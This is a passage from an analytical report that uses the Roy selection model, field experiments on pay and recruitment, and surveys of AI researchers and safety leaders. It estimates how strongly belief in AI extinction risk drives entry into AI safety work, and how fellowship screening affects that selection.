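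Women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply when they saw the highest figure instead of the lowest, while women who had volunteered were 36% less likely to. When Deserranno let the 301 women BRAC hired donate privately to a public health charity, those who had seen the highest figure gave 55% less than those who had seen the lowest. They were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Some of the difference in quitting must have been due to disappointment at earning less than the leaflet had led them to expect, but accounting for how much the women cared about others shrank it by 40%.

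*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia that varied advertised career prospects instead of pay. In 2010 the government was recruiting two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. Recruitment posters in a randomly chosen half of the 48 districts promised a route to better-paid medical jobs, and those in the other half promised a chance to serve the community.

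The career posters attracted applicants whose exam results were about a fifth of a standard deviation better. These applicants cared somewhat less about their communities on average (a score of 2.34 against 2.51), though the difference could be due to chance. The most able applicants in both groups cared equally. The hiring panels mostly picked the most able, so the recruits from the career posters were more talented and just as caring. They made 29% more household visits than the other recruits, and the share of young children in their areas who were underweight was 25% lower.

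Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a version of the Roy model. Able people have better alternatives, so an able person who applies for a modest job must care a great deal about it. The most able applicants are therefore also the most caring, even if ability and caring are unrelated in the population. Better career prospects attract people of higher ability, who apply only if they care about the job, but also less caring people of lower ability. Whether the organisation ends up with less caring staff depends on which of these applicants it hires.

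### Why the results differ

Deserranno explains the difference from Mexico and Zambia by arguing that the Ugandan women drew conclusions about the job from its pay. Both BRAC and the job, which mixed health care with selling, were new to their villages. In a separate experiment with 6,844 women, those who saw the highest pay figure were 17% more likely than those who saw the lowest to think that people did the job mainly to earn money. Applicants in Mexico and Zambia were considering salaried government jobs with an employer they already knew, so they had less to learn from the pay.

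The Ugandan women also differed little in education and income. If hardly anyone has a much better alternative, a higher salary can't draw many able people away from one. It mostly attracts people who were staying away because they didn't care enough. Outside pay varied more among the Mexican applicants, who came from community colleges, and the higher salary attracted people who had previously earned more.

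The studies also measured motivation differently. Applicants in Mexico answered questions about civic duty and compassion during an exam for a job. Applicants in Zambia were scored on a combination of a question about staying in the community and a picture they chose to show how closely they identified with it. In Uganda the women gave up money in private, which is much harder to fake. Part of the disagreement may come from applicants in Mexico and Zambia trying to make a good impression.

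### Do the experiments apply to AI safety?

Of these findings, the one about unfamiliar employers probably applies best to AI safety. A small new nonprofit is about as unfamiliar to most applicants as BRAC was in those villages. A graduate who knows little about the field may take a very high salary on an AI company's safety team as a sign that the work serves the company's products, which might put off the graduates most worried about extinction. Researchers who have worked in the field for years already know what the jobs involve, so they should learn little from the pay, as in Mexico.

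The Zambian result suggests that hiring practices matter too. If higher salaries attract many moderately worried applicants, but employers hire only the best of them, the staff could stay about as worried as before. This requires outside pay to rise more than proportionally with ability, which seems likely in AI, given what companies pay their top researchers.

The Mexican and Zambian cases resemble AI safety much less in the amounts of money involved. The higher Mexican salary was a third more than the lower one, while an AI researcher's best offer can be several times what a safety job pays. About half of the Zambians qualified to apply had been out of work or working unpaid during the previous year, so many had almost no outside pay to give up, which is rarely true of machine learning researchers.

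None of the experiments measured a belief like the risk estimate, either. People in rural Zambia already know that children fall ill, whereas potential AI safety researchers disagree about whether the disaster they would be working to prevent is at all likely. Higher pay could attract people who care just as much about others but think the risk is low.

In the Mexican study, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi estimated that a 1% rise in pay brought in about 2% more workers. If safety research responded the same way, raising all its salaries by 30% would enlarge the field by about 70%. With an initial entry share of 1% and a ρ of 0.5, the mean shift would fall from 1.33 to 1.24, and the typical researcher's estimate in the illustrative population would fall from 56% to 51%.

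## What do surveys show, and how much sorting on belief do they imply?

In the surveys that come closest to measuring the model's inputs, the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% and the typical leader in AI safety puts it at 25%. If selection caused that whole gap and 1% of AI researchers went into safety, the correlation ρ between belief and entry would be about 0.3. That is below the 0.5 expected if belief were one of four equally important, uncorrelated traits that determined entry. But the leaders agree with one another much more than the model predicts, so selection can't be the full explanation.

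### What AI researchers think

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). All of them divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, on the assumption that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

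Each person also answered one of three questions about extinction. For 1,321 of them, the question was how likely progress in AI was to end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is the version closest to the risk estimate. Kauk (2026) compared these answers with those of AI models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The human answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

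The answers depend on the wording. When a different group gave the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same disaster, 51% said at least 10%, compared with 47% for the question above. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the disaster, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. This small difference moves the median from 5% to 10% because so many people give one of those two numbers.

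Only 15% of those invited took part. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, which would make the population look more worried than it is. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying participants and revealing little about the content beforehand, and they found no sign of a large bias. About 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so activists didn't dominate the sample.

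Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. That fits a positive ρ, since people usually think about a subject before making it their job, but it would also happen if thinking about AI risk made people more worried.

Many AI researchers approve of safety research without wanting to do it. In the same survey, 70% thought society should give it a higher priority. Another question was about the problem that an advanced AI might do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. More than half called this very important or among the most important problems in the field, but they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. In the choice equation, such people may have a fairly high $p$ but think $e$, the effect of a year's work, is low.

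These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, repeated it in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described those results as coming soon in October 2025. A more recent survey suggests that worry has grown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, though the two questions differ. Support for a slowdown can't be converted into a probability of extinction, because a person can want slower progress for the sake of jobs or privacy, so the 2023 figures remain the best ones for the calculation.

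### What people in AI safety think

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security, a private meeting about threats to humanity's future, surveyed the people due to attend, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in existential risk and AI safety. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability given for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people said 70% or more.

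These 59 people aren't a random sample of AI safety researchers. Some of them work on policy or run organisations, and they all had to become prominent enough to be invited. No survey seems to have asked a large random sample of ordinary AI safety researchers for the same probability, so this report has to use the leaders' answers as a proxy for the field's.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* allows a rough check against a second group. It describes its forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals, as having views that are fairly common among people in AI safety. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes. In 2023, 38% of AI researchers gave at least 10% on a very similar question.

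Those two percentages are enough to estimate the gap, without converting anyone's answer to log-odds. On a bell curve, a point with 38% of the curve above it is 0.31 standard deviations above the average, and a point with 75% above it is 0.67 standard deviations below. So if opinions vary equally in both groups, the forecasters are about one standard deviation more worried than the AI researchers. This is only weak evidence about the field, because the forecasters chose to take part in a forecasting exercise and not all of them work on safety.

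A forecasting tournament in 2022 found a much smaller gap. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction. The specialists' odds were about 1.6 times those of the AI experts, a difference that could be chance with so few people, whereas the summit leaders' odds of disaster are more than six times those of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The tournament asked only about extinction, which may explain part of the contrast, because a person can think that humanity will probably lose control of its future and still expect it to survive.

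### Surveys about worries and values

Other surveys asked AI researchers questions whose answers can't be used in the formula. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that reached more than 4,000 researchers, of whom only about 3% named existential risk as their main worry. This can be consistent with a median estimate of 5% for extinction, because someone can give that estimate and still worry more about a harm they consider nearly certain. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% thought that false information spread by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the eleven worries they asked about.

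The 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, in which safety researchers mostly rejected the idea that people overstate the risks, has the same limitation. Of the experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but a person could agree with that whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%.

Information about concern for the long-term future is even scarcer. The company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers about their values. Everyone in that sample had already entered the field, so Berkson's paradox could hide a connection between values and worry.

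No published survey seems to measure risk estimates, comparative advantage, concern for the future and outside pay in the same people, so we cannot yet estimate ρ directly by calculating each person's entry index. We can instead ask what ρ would have produced the gap in average beliefs.

### Working backwards from the gap

The mean shift is σ × ρ × λ, so ρ is the mean shift divided by σ × λ. To calculate ρ, we need the gap between the two groups, the spread of opinion in the population, and the share of the population that enters.

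In log-odds, the AI researchers' median of 5% is −2.94 and the leaders' median of 25% is −1.10, a gap of 1.85. If the log-odds in each group follow a bell curve, their median equals their average, so the medians can be used as the average log-odds.

A bell curve in log-odds with a standard deviation (σ) of 2.4 fits the survey's median of 5% and average probability of 16.2%. It implies that the probabilities have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, which is what Kauk reports, and that one person in twenty gives an estimate above 73%, close to the surveyed 70%. The curve fits less well in the middle. It implies that 38% of people say at least 10%, but 47% did, partly because people round their answers to 10%.

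Dividing 1.85 by 2.4 gives a shift of 0.77 standard deviations. The last step is to divide by λ, which depends on how many people enter.

| Share who enter | Selection intensity (λ) | Implied ρ | Belief's share of index variance (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.44 | 19% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.29 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.23 | 5% |

If belief is uncorrelated with the other traits, as the last column assumes, a ρ of 0.29 means that belief counts about half as much as each of three other equally weighted traits. The leaders' estimates are far below the 93% or more that everyone in the field would give if 1% entered on belief alone.

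The general survey also suggests that many worried researchers work outside AI safety. On the fitted curve, about 22% of AI researchers put the risk at 25% or more, which makes them at least as worried as the typical leader. Safety researchers have presumably thought extensively about the effects of smarter-than-human AI, but only about 10% of all respondents had done so. At least half of this worried group must therefore work on something else.

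The implied ρ is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that belief influenced anybody's choice. In an earlier example, nobody considered their risk estimate when choosing a job, but belief had a 0.4 correlation with concern, and ρ came to 0.23. With an entry share of 0.1%, a ρ of 0.23 would produce the entire gap between 5% and 25%.

The calculation also assumes that people already held their present estimates when they entered the field. If half the gap arose afterwards, for instance because their work made them more worried, all three values of ρ would halve.

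### How many people could have entered?

A headcount of the field would narrow the range only if we also knew how many people could have joined. If the population were the roughly 20,000 researchers Grace and colleagues invited to their survey, and 1,000 of them (an invented figure) worked in AI safety, the entry share would be 5% and ρ would be 0.37. If the population were ten times as large because it also included software engineers and students who had never published, the same 1,000 people would make the share 0.5% and ρ 0.27.

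The summit's leaders are a smaller group than the field, so the relevant share is smaller still. If there are 100 such leaders and they came from the 20,000 published researchers, the share is 0.5% again, with the same ρ of 0.27. Here ρ describes the whole path to prominence, including hiring and promotion as well as the decision to enter.

A tenfold error in the population size changes ρ by less than a third. Sampling error matters about as much, because the sample has only 59 people. The true median among people like them could plausibly be from about 18% to 34%, which corresponds to a ρ between 0.22 and 0.36 at a 1% entry share.

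### How much do AI researchers really disagree?

An error in σ matters more than an error in the entry share, because ρ is inversely proportional to σ. The value of 2.4 for σ is based almost entirely on the more worried half of the sample. At least one respondent in twenty answered 0%, which has no log-odds. Some of these respondents probably meant "less than 1%" and others "less than one in a million". Those two answers are 9.2 apart in log-odds, about five times the gap between the AI researchers and the leaders.

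Exact answers to this kind of question can be extremely low. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of estimates from experts and superforecasters ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. A bell curve with that range has a standard deviation of about 4 on a natural-log scale.

However, the general question that all the AI researchers answered in 2023 suggests less disagreement. Its median was also 5%, but its mean was only 9%, which fits a standard deviation of about 1.3. Respondents had to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, which may have discouraged them from assigning very high probabilities to the worst one.

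The next table shows how much the result depends on this choice. The medians stay at 5% and 25% in every row, and only the spread of opinion in the population changes.

| Spread of log-odds in the population (σ) | ρ if 10% enter | ρ if 1% enter | ρ if 0.1% enter | Predicted spread among entrants, if 1% enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (the tournament) | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| 2.4 (the extinction question) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
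| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.35 |
| 1.3 (the general question) | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 1.1 |

At a 1% entry share, answers to two questions put to the same AI researchers in the same month imply different values of ρ. The extinction question gives 0.29, at which belief seems to have been a minor reason for entering. The other question gives 0.53, which would mean belief counted about as much as each of the other traits. The extinction question is closer to what the leaders were asked, so 0.29 is the more reasonable estimate, but the data can't rule out 0.5.

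### The leaders agree too much

The last column of the table provides a test, because the leaders' survey also reports the spread of their answers. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, or from −1.82 to 0 in log-odds. The middle half of a bell curve spans 1.35 standard deviations, so the leaders' standard deviation is about 1.82 / 1.35, which is also 1.35.

With a ρ of 0.29, the model predicts 2.3, so the middle half of the leaders' answers should have run from about 7% to 61%. When belief is a minor reason for entering the field, people with all sorts of beliefs should enter for other reasons, and the field should disagree almost as much as the population does.

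The low answers account for most of the mismatch. The model predicts that about a fifth of the leaders, or twelve people, would put the risk below 5%, but none did. The high answers fit much better, with about twelve people predicted at 70% or more and nine observed.

Selecting more strongly on belief would narrow the spread but also push the average far above 25%. With σ at 2.4 and 1% entering, a ρ of 0.87 would reduce the spread to about 1.35, but the typical entrant would then put the risk at 93%. No value of ρ fits both of the leaders' figures, so something else must differ between the two groups or between the two surveys.

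### Careless answers in the large survey

Perhaps AI researchers disagree less than their answers suggest. Someone who has never thought about extinction may answer 1% one day and 10% the next. These random differences would inflate σ but couldn't influence anyone's career. Grace and colleagues mention an extreme example, in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

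With the spread in the 1.5 row of the table, both of the leaders' figures would fit at a 1% entry share. The belief–entry correlation would then be 0.46, close to the value for four equal traits. But about 60% of the variance in the AI researchers' log-odds would have to be noise, and the leaders' answers would have to contain almost none. The leaders have surely thought about the question more, but their comments suggest that they didn't all interpret it the same way.

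### Different questions

The leaders' question asked about human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, so some of the risk they reported may come from nuclear war or engineered diseases. Including these other causes raises low estimates proportionally much more than high ones. If each leader saw a 5% risk from other causes, someone who put the risk from AI at 1% would answer about 6%, and someone who put it at 50% would answer 52.5%. No one would answer less than 5%, which is the lowest answer the leaders gave.

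Removing that 5% lowers their median for AI alone to 21% and widens their spread from 1.35 to 1.6. The implied ρ at a 1% entry share falls from 0.29 to 0.25. This explains part of the mismatch, but the model would still predict a spread of about 2.3.

The leaders also interpreted "disempowerment" in different ways. One put extinction itself below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another counted disempowerment only if few or no human values survived. The AI researchers' question specified disempowerment as severe and permanent as extinction, so fewer scenarios should have qualified. But it had no deadline, which should have allowed more scenarios to qualify, while the leaders considered only the years up to 2100.

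The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI improved a lot in between. If the typical AI researcher's estimate had risen to 10% by February 2026, the gap would shrink from 1.85 to 1.10 and ρ would fall to 0.17. Changes over time could explain much of the difference in averages, but they don't obviously explain why the leaders agree so closely.

### Discussion inside the field

People who work together read the same papers and argue with each other, so their estimates may converge. For the spread to fall from 2.3 to 1.35, each leader would have had to move their log-odds about 40% of the way towards the group's average. This needn't change the average, so the implied ρ of 0.29 would stay the same.

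One critic said the summit's survey reflected an echo chamber, because the organisers had invited people who shared an outlook, asked them to read memos by central figures, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. Even if they had, most of the leaders had presumably been discussing AI risk for years and may already have influenced one another's views.

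AI models are an extreme example of how shared reading can make beliefs more alike. Kauk asked 241 models the extinction question, and their answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the standard deviation among human AI researchers. Kauk considers it plausible that the models reflect an average of what people have written, and notes that newer models' answers may be closer together because those models share more training data.

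However, convergence doesn't fully explain the missing low estimates, because it should pull high and low answers alike toward the middle. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.35, about five of the 59 leaders would still have put the risk below 5%.

### A minimum level of worry

The leaders may instead have had to meet a separate minimum for belief in the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1% is unlikely to be invited to a summit about existential risk, however talented or caring they are, and may never have thought of joining the field.

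Suppose that only researchers with a risk estimate of at least 7% can become leaders, and that a higher estimate doesn't change their chances. On the fitted curve, 44% of AI researchers meet this condition, and traits unrelated to these beliefs then determine which few of them become leaders. The next table compares this rule with the entry index.

| | Leaders' answers | Entry index (ρ = 0.29, 1% enter) | Bar at 7% |
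|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Mean | 34% | 35% | 34% |
| Middle half | 14–50% | 7–61% | 13–50% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 24 | 32 | 25 |
| Share at 70% or more | 15% | 20% | 13% |
| Share below 5% | 0% | 21% | 0% |

The bar fits well for such a simple rule. Its height is set to match the survey's median, and nothing else in the column is adjusted. The 59 leaders' answers closely resemble those of a random sample from the most worried 44% of AI researchers.

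That doesn't prove such a bar exists. The idea came after the data, the sample is small, and discussion and differences in question wording could together produce similar figures. A sharp cut-off at 7% is also implausible, since people don't choose careers by a single number. A gradual version, in which very sceptical people almost never enter the field and differences among worried people matter little, would give nearly the same result.

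If something like the bar is right, a single ρ poorly describes how belief affects entry. Belief would exclude more than half of AI researchers, but someone who put the risk at 10% would be as likely to enter as someone who put it at 60%, other things equal. The field's median would still be five times the population's, but among researchers who cleared the bar, talent, concern, pay or friends would determine who went into safety.

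## Do the results hold if the simple assumptions are dropped?

Under much weaker assumptions, selection still makes AI safety researchers more worried than the population, but the size of the shift changes a lot. With four equal traits and 1% entering, the typical entrant in the illustrative population put the risk at 56%. If people choose by the logarithm of the probability instead of the log-odds, that figure drops to 32%. If employers pick entrants at random from a larger group of applicants, it drops to 30%. Employers who prefer people with similar views can raise it well above 56%.

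### Without the bell curve

Let $D$ be 1 for people who enter and 0 for everyone else. Whatever shape the distribution of beliefs has,

$$\text{mean shift} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, D)}{s}$$

Entrants are more worried than the population on average whenever more worried people are more likely to enter. This is the case if belief counts in favour of entering and is unrelated to the other traits, even without a normal distribution.

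The formula σ × ρ × λ needs the bell curve for two reasons. First, the values of λ are specific to the tail of a normal distribution. Second, the straight-line rule splits a person's belief into a part that the entry index predicts and a remainder that is assumed to be independent of the index. Heckman notes that this independence follows from normality and does not hold in general.

Honore and Heckman studied which implications of the Roy model hold without assuming that skills are normally distributed. Most of the main ones hold if differences in skill are log-concave, but few hold for more general skill distributions. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its height never bends upwards. The normal distribution is log-concave because the logarithm of its height is an upside-down parabola. Honore and Heckman's counterexamples use log-convex distributions, for which the logarithm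 bends upwards.

Log-concavity limits how long the tail can be. Bagnoli and Bergstrom (2004), in *Log-concave Probability and its Applications*, explain this with machines that break down. If the distribution of ages at breakdown is log-concave, an older machine has less time left on average than a newer one. Similarly, the higher a cut-off is, the less the people who clear it exceed it on average. On a bell curve, the top 10% are on average 0.47 standard deviations above their cut-off, and the top 0.1% are 0.28 above theirs.

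The next table compares three populations with the same standard deviation, in which belief alone decides who enters. The double exponential is the borderline case, where the average entrant always exceeds the cut-off by the same amount. The long-tailed curve is Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which is log-convex beyond one standard deviation from the average.

| Share who enter | Bell curve | Double exponential | Long-tailed curve |
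|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.85 | 1.68 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 3.47 | 4.04 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 5.10 | 8.90 |

The shape of the distribution hardly matters when a tenth of the population enters, but when only one person in a thousand enters, the long tail makes the shift more than two and a half times as large. The earlier advice that a rough guess at the entry share is enough therefore holds only if the tail is thin.

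A long tail also changes how much entrants disagree. *Multiple Skills* (Heckman 2022) gives the formula for the spread of log wages within a sector and notes that selection narrows this spread for every log-concave distribution. *Sharp Bounds and Testability of a Roy Model of STEM Major Choices* (Mourifié, Henry and Méango 2019) credits Honore and Heckman with the same finding about inequality within sectors. The top 1% on a bell curve differ from one another less than a third as much as the population does, but on the long-tailed curve they differ 2.4 times as much as the population does, because a few of them have extremely high values.

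The tails also matter for Roy's original question, whether letting people choose their jobs makes earnings more equal than assigning jobs at random. *Notes on the 'Shape' of Distributions* (Jewitt, 2004) considers a simple case in which people's skills at different jobs are independent and follow the same distribution. In that case, the answer depends on how fat the distribution's tails are, not on its average or spread.

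### Which traits have long tails?

A long tail has opposite effects depending on which trait has it. The next table shows the shift in belief when belief and concern are unrelated and equally important.

| Share who enter | Both on bell curves | Belief has long tails | Concern has long tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.16 | 1.29 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 3.39 | 1.22 |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 8.6 | 0.53 |

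In the last column, the field becomes less worried as it becomes more selective. The people with the highest index nearly always have it because their concern is enormous, and people that concerned enter the field whatever they believe. This can't happen with bell curves, because an extreme index then nearly always comes from being fairly high on both traits.

Concern could plausibly have a tail like this. One person may care only about their family, another about everyone alive, and a third about trillions of people who might live in the distant future. Even on a logarithmic scale, the third person's concern is far greater than that of the other two. If the most committed part of the field consists of a few people like the third, their risk estimates could be fairly ordinary.

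There is less sign of a long upper tail in belief, since the bell curve fitted to the 2023 survey of AI researchers nearly matches their highest estimates. The long tail is at the bottom, among people who answer one in a million or zero.

Extreme sceptics would hardly ever enter AI safety, so how low their estimates are has almost no effect on who enters the field, but it does affect the population's average. Suppose a tenth of the population lowered their estimates from one in a thousand to one in a million. The field would have the same members, yet the population's average log-odds would fall by 0.69 and the mean shift would grow by the same amount. The median would not change, which is a good reason to compare medians when the population includes extreme sceptics.

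### Log probability or log-odds?

The choice equation uses $\ln p$, but the calculations of the shift use the log-odds instead. The two scales diverge at high estimates.

| Change in risk estimate | Change in ln p | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 1.61 | 1.65 |
| 5% to 25% | 1.61 | 1.85 |
| 50% to 90% | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.10 | 2.40 |

Raising someone's estimate of the risk from 50% to 90% is a larger change in log-odds than raising it from 5% to 25%, but in the choice equation it pushes them towards safety work little more than a third as strongly. Someone who puts the risk at 90% expects their work to do 1.8 times as much good as someone at 50% does, and a pay cut 1.8 times as large would cancel the difference. Someone certain of disaster has only twice as much reason to enter as someone at 50%.

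Using $\ln p$ makes no difference if belief alone decides who enters, because both scales rank people in the same order, but it matters when other traits also count. In the illustrative population, if the other three traits contribute as much as before and 1% of people enter, the mean shift is 0.92 standard deviations instead of 1.33, and the typical entrant puts the risk at 32% instead of 56%. Fewer entrants have high estimates because high estimates no longer give people much of an advantage over moderate ones.

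This also brings the model closer to the leaders' survey, whose results fitted a rule that excluded people below about 7% and ignored differences in belief above that. On the $\ln p$ scale, belief works a little like a gradual version of that rule. A person at 0.1% needs fifty times as much concern as a person at 5% to have the same index, whereas a person at 50% needs only 1.8 times as much as a person at 90%. The match is incomplete, because about one entrant in eight would still put the risk below 5%, and none of the 59 leaders did.

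Very high estimates of the risk could even discourage people from entering the field. The choice equation assumes that a year of work reduces the risk by the same fraction, however large the risk is. If it instead lowers the log-odds of disaster by a small fixed amount, the probability $p$ falls by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at 50%. Someone who puts the risk at 99% would then have as little reason to enter as someone who puts it at 1%.

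The leaders' answers show no sign of this. On the curve fitted to AI researchers, about 21% give an estimate between 14% and 50%, and about 6% give at least 70%. Among the leaders, about half gave an estimate in the lower range and about 15% gave one in the higher range. Estimates in each range are about two and a half times as common among the leaders, though only nine leaders gave at least 70%.

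### An example with three opinions

The main result can be checked by counting, without curves. Suppose that risk estimates of 1%, 10% and 50% are equally common, that weights of 1, 10 and 100 on the harm are equally common, and that the estimates and weights are unrelated. This gives nine groups of equal size. People enter if their estimate times their weight is at least 5, and the groups that enter are in bold in the table.

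| Risk estimate | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 | **10** |
| 50% | 0.5 | **5** | **50** |

A third of the population enters. Of the three groups that enter, one has an estimate of 10% and two have 50%, so the entrants' average is 36.7%, compared with 20.3% in the population. If everyone's weight were 10, a third would still enter, but all would come from the 50% row. Differences in concern therefore lower the entrants' average from 50% to 36.7% without changing the size of the field.

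Measured in $\ln p$, the shift with both traits is 71% of the shift with belief alone. The formula for normal traits predicts 65%, which is close given that this population has only three opinions and so is far from normally distributed.

The formula is less accurate about what happens when entry gets harder. If the threshold rises from 5 to 10, the people with an estimate of 50% and a weight of 10 drop out. The two remaining groups have estimates of 10% and 50%, so the average falls to 30%. With bell curves and a positive ρ, making the field more selective always raises the average estimate. Here the average falls because the higher threshold removes a block of worried people all at once. Real estimates are also clustered, since many people round to 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%.

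### When employers choose

So far we have assumed that anyone who wants to enter AI safety can. In reality, employers, fellowships and grant funders turn people away. Suppose 10% of the population would like to enter and one in ten of them gets in. The field is still 1% of the population, but people's own choices narrowed the pool only to 10%.

If the successful applicants are a random tenth of all applicants, they are on average as worried as the whole group. With a ρ of 0.5, the shift is 0.5 × 1.75, or 0.88. Calculating λ from the size of the field would overestimate the shift by half, at 1.33.

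Employers try not to hire at random, so the next table assumes that they score applicants and hire the top tenth. The four traits are equal and uncorrelated in the population, and each score correlates at 0.5 with one trait and is otherwise noise.

| The employer's score correlates with | Mean shift in standard deviations | Typical entrant's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.88 | 30% |
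| Comparative advantage | 0.70 | 22% |
| Outside pay | 1.07 | 41% |
| Risk estimate | 1.60 | 71% |

Hiring on skill can lower or raise the shift, depending on which skill employers measure. It lowers the shift if they select people with a comparative advantage in safety research. This is Berkson's paradox again, because applicants who are unusually well suited to the work didn't need to be very worried to apply. If employers could measure comparative advantage perfectly and hired on nothing else, the shift would fall to 0.49.

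But other employers also value some skills, such as programming. Applicants with these skills give up more money, so they tend to be more worried or more caring than other applicants. Hiring these applicants raises the shift, much as the Zambian hiring panels got caring staff by choosing the most able applicants. In the model, general talent doesn't affect who applies, so hiring for it would leave the shift at 0.88.

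Hiring for shared views has the largest effect. A hiring score that is mostly noise but correlates at 0.5 with worry raises the shift above 1.33, its value under free entry. In that case, the field's high average partly reflects what employers believe, or what they think a good candidate believes.

Rationing also makes a person's career weaker evidence of their skills. In Roy's village, people take whichever job pays them more, so a person who fishes must earn more by fishing than by hunting. *Fragility of Joint Identification in the Roy Model* (Hoshino, Shinoda and Otsu, 2026) points out that Honore and Heckman's method for recovering people's skills from their earnings depends on knowing that rule. With rationing, a programmer at a technology company may have preferred the salary there, or may have been rejected by five safety fellowships.

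### How hard is it to get in?

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, made offers to 126 of its 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, or 5.7% (*How many applicants made it to each stage?*). *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, a guide for people considering the Pivotal fellowship, puts Pivotal's acceptance rate at roughly 3.5% and describes rates below 5% as very common in AI safety. SPAR, which matches applicants with research projects, is easier to get into. In autumn 2025 it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 20% of those who applied to three to five.

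If the whole field accepted 5.7% of would-be entrants at random and made up 1% of the population, 17.5% of the population would have wanted to join. The shift would then be only 0.74, and the typical entrant would put the risk at 24%. At Pivotal's acceptance rate of 3.5%, the shift would be 0.60.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because people can apply more than once. Someone with an independent 5% chance at each of ten fellowships has a 40% chance of getting into at least one, compared with about 10% for someone who tries only two. The chances aren't independent, since applicants send the same CV to every fellowship, but persistence must help somewhat. People who keep trying after several rejections are probably more worried or more caring than those who give up, so persistence is another way for belief to affect who gets in.

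*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post updated in September 2026, says that each fellowship turns down hundreds and sometimes thousands of people, some of whom may leave AI safety entirely. A survey of the field would miss those who leave, even though they chose the field.

Low acceptance rates also affect who applies. The Pivotal guide treats an application as a bet. In its example, a professional's current job would pay £16,000 during the fellowship, which pays £7,500. Applying takes £180 worth of time, teaches the professional something worth £10, and has a 10% chance of success. The professional should therefore apply only if the fellowship's other benefits, including the good they expect to do, are worth at least £10,200 to them. With a 3.5% chance, those benefits would have to be worth about £13,400.

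An undergraduate in the same guide has a 2% chance but would give up only £3,000. The bet is worth taking even if the undergraduate values the fellowship only for the money. Tough competition therefore discourages moderately worried people with good jobs more than it does students.

### What do fellowships select for?

MATS mostly screens for skill in the middle stage of its selection process. For its largest track, experimental research, the score that decides who reaches the final stage is 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. The middle stage removed about 60% of the applicants who had passed the first screen. Mentors then chose from the remaining 804.

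Views matter at other points. In its advice to applicants, MATS asks for people who are "genuinely committed to alignment, security, and responsible governance" and already know the main models of AI risk. An internal analysis, MATS (2026), describes a "ToC alignment score" as a cheap and effective screen. ToC probably stands for theory of change, an applicant's account of how their work would reduce the risk. References from AI safety organisations also predicted selection better than any other type of reference, which favours people who already know the field.

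Other programmes ask for a similar mix. USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists strong Python programming as the main technical requirement, along with an interest in reducing the potentially catastrophic consequences of advanced AI. Applicants don't need a PhD or previous machine learning experience.

Someone who puts the risk at 2% could still want to reduce it and so meet these requirements, which therefore resemble a minimum level of worry more than a preference for the most worried applicants. Organisations also see only what applicants write, and according to the post on rejection letters, some applicants alter their information to suit each fellowship. Both points suggest that the correlation between a fellowship's choices and people's actual risk estimates is well below 0.5.

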